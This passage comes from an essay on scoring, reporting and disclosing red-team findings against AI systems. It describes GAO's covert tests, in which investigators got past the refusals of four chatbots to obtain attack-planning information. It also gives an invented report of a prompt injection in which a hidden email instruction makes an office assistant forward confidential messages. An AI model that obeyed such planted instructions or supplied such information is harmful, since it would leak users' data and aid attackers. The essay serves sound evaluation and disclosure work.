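| Does a victim have to act? | Yes, by pasting the page | Yes, by uploading the invoice | No |
| Damage | Low, to integrity | Low, to integrity | High, to confidentiality |
| Base score | 4.3 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Importance to this owner | Low | High | High |
| Adjusted score | 3.6 (low) | 5.0 (medium) | 9.3 (critical) |

The severity of a single weakness in one model therefore ranges from low to critical, so a developer that gave it only one score would mislead at least one of the owners.

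In the earlier example, a harmful case cost $1 at the chatbot and $2,000 at the insurer, yet both have the same base score. CVSS rates damage to data and systems, and doesn't count money lost because a customer believed a false promise. It also has only two levels of difficulty, so it can't distinguish an attack that works 2 per cent of the time from one that works 40 per cent. And if the office requires approval before the assistant sends anything, and the scorer records the approval as an action by the victim, the score falls only to 8.3, even though in practice the approval step could stop nearly every attack.

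OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has been developing a scoring system for AI agents that starts from CVSS. Its 2025 draft (version 0.5) rated each of ten features of an agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. It averaged their total with the CVSS base score, then adjusted the result for how far attackers were already using the flaw. If the office assistant's features totalled 6 and the flaw's CVSS base score was 7.5, the score before that adjustment would be (7.5 + 6) / 2, or 6.75.

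Unlike CVSS, the draft would give a higher score to an agent that acts alone with many tools than to one that only looks up claims. But averaging can make a serious flaw look milder, as it does here. The office assistant's owner would learn more about what to change from the success rate, a list of what the assistant can do without approval, and an estimate of the damage from one success than from a single number.

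### What laboratories publish and what the law requires

System cards report adversarial tests as aggregate rates, so they leave out most individual findings. They can still give the conditions a reader needs to interpret those rates. Anthropic's recent cards do this fairly well for prompt injection, since they often report results with and without safeguards and for different numbers of attempts. An operator can therefore see which published configuration is most like its own product.

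For its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI relied heavily on language models to grade replies and reported the share that were not unsafe. Readers can therefore see what counted as success and what type of judge was used, but a small difference between two models means little without the judge's error rates on each. Anthropic's paired results also show how much the safeguards contribute. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red could not show this because it left the safeguards out. Neither company's rates can describe a product whose tools and permissions the operator chose.

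Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The technical documentation for these models must include a detailed description of how the provider carried out this testing, where applicable. The provider must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but these provisions do not require it to publish each finding.

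Article 55 also requires the same providers to report serious incidents, and Article 73 sets a similar requirement for high-risk AI systems. Longpre and colleagues, who cite Article 73 as an example of emerging rules, define an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. If a tester gets the office assistant to forward invented messages to a test address, the assistant has a vulnerability but nobody has suffered a loss. Under a duty to report only incidents, the operator could keep the result to itself until an attacker found the same weakness.

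### The covert tests of 2026

In November 2026, newspapers and broadcasters reported that four chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks in tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its staff tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. Two platforms gave information for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and two for attacks on the electrical grid. All four applied safeguards, such as refusals or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques in less than 12 hours.

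GAO checked the information better than many red-teaming studies do, through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators assembled the attack plans from the platforms' replies, outside sources and their own experience. A reader would need to know how much of each plan came from the chatbot. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from, and GAO referred the company to its description of the methods. The finding is therefore that a chatbot supplied information useful for planning an attack, and a headline saying that a chatbot planned one would slightly overstate it.

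GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without a model and so hadn't measured the benefit to an attacker, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The objection is fair, because measuring that benefit would require comparing the time taken and the quality of the results between people using the chatbots and similar people using only a search engine. Without that comparison, the chatbots may have saved weeks, but the tests don't establish that they did.

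GAO tested each platform only once, with a randomly assigned scenario. Four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47 per cent, even if the four are a fair sample of such attempts. Readers also can't use the results to rank the platforms, because GAO tested some with the bomb scenario and others with the grid scenario. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic on both points. GAO's detailed results don't name the platforms, so readers couldn't rank them anyway.

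A test in this sense could include many messages. One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third received harmless answers, another third were refused, and others were steered towards something safer. Kevin Walsh, who directs such audits at GAO, replied that the investigators still got what they wanted. Both accounts can be true, because the company's count is closer to a rate per message, while GAO's result concerns a persistent person with several hours to try. That person is the more relevant attacker here.

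Account type could also have affected the result. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it treats paid US accounts, the kind GAO used, as less risky than free or foreign ones. A tester with a free account abroad might therefore face stricter moderation from the same model. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that in the two grid tests, the platforms removed some information after displaying it. A safeguard did work, but only after the investigators had a chance to read the answer.

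All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI identified three replies that fell short of its policies and said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that produced them. This is some evidence of progress, but it doesn't show what Astra would do if an investigator reworded the prompts after each refusal, as a real attacker would.

GAO withheld its prompts from the public and, according to ABC News, shared its findings with the companies on request. That is a reasonable way to handle dangerous material, but in an October letter Anthropic was still asking for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results. The tests are good evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards of all four products in spring 2026, but they are weak evidence of how much danger the products added and no evidence of which was safest.

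### A report that another tester could rerun

The following report describes the office assistant's weakness. All the details are invented, and the mailbox contained no real messages.

| Field | Entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | Office assistant 2.4, model release of 4 May 2026; tested on 12 October 2026 | Testing a later version and rejecting a true finding |
| Access | Business account in the UK, through the web mailbox | Overlooking rules that apply only to some accounts or countries |
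| Configuration | Standard system prompt (copy attached), temperature 0.7, no extended reasoning, provider's filter on | Blaming the model for the effect of a setting |
| Permissions | Reads all incoming mail; can send without approval | Assuming the same damage in a product that can't send |
| Attacker | A stranger who knows the address, sends one email and sees no reply | Comparing the result with one from an insider or a more persistent attacker |
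| Attack | A supplier's email with a hidden instruction to forward messages about the merger; exact text only for the owner and the model's developer | Rerunning a paraphrase that works differently, or arming other attackers |
| Success | A message about the merger arrives at an outside test address | Counting a mere promise to forward, or missing a forward that comes with a refusal |
| Judge | A program checks the test address; a person reads every success and 30 failures | Hiding the judge's mistakes in the rate |
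| Attempts | 300 emails, each to a fresh copy of the mailbox; 12 successes, or 4% (95% interval 2.3% to 6.9%); all logs attached | Passing off one lucky success, or the best of 300, as a typical result |
| Control | The same 300 emails without the instruction; no messages forwarded | Blaming the attack for something the assistant does anyway |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1 base score 7.5; 9.3 for this owner | Copying the score to a product where the damage differs |
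| Test of repair | No success in 130 new attempts, then a search for new wordings | Declaring the weakness fixed after ten failed attacks |
| Disclosure | Owner and model's developer told on 14 October; public summary after 90 days | Publishing before anyone has had time to act |

The figure of 130 allows for uncertainty in the original rate. If the assistant still forwarded messages 2.3 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in the interval, all 130 attempts would fail by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The search for new wordings is necessary because the owner may have blocked only the sentence in the report.

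Suppose a second tester sends the email 100 times and nothing is forwarded. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 2 per cent if the true forwarding rate is 4 per cent, but about 10 per cent if the true rate is 2.3 per cent. The tester can then compare the two set-ups field by field. The developer may have updated the model, or the second account may require approval before emailing outside addresses. Either would explain the result without making the first report wrong.

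The insurer could also use the report. Its assistant can't send email, so its testers would put the hidden instruction in an invoice, aim for a false promise of cover instead, and measure the rate again.
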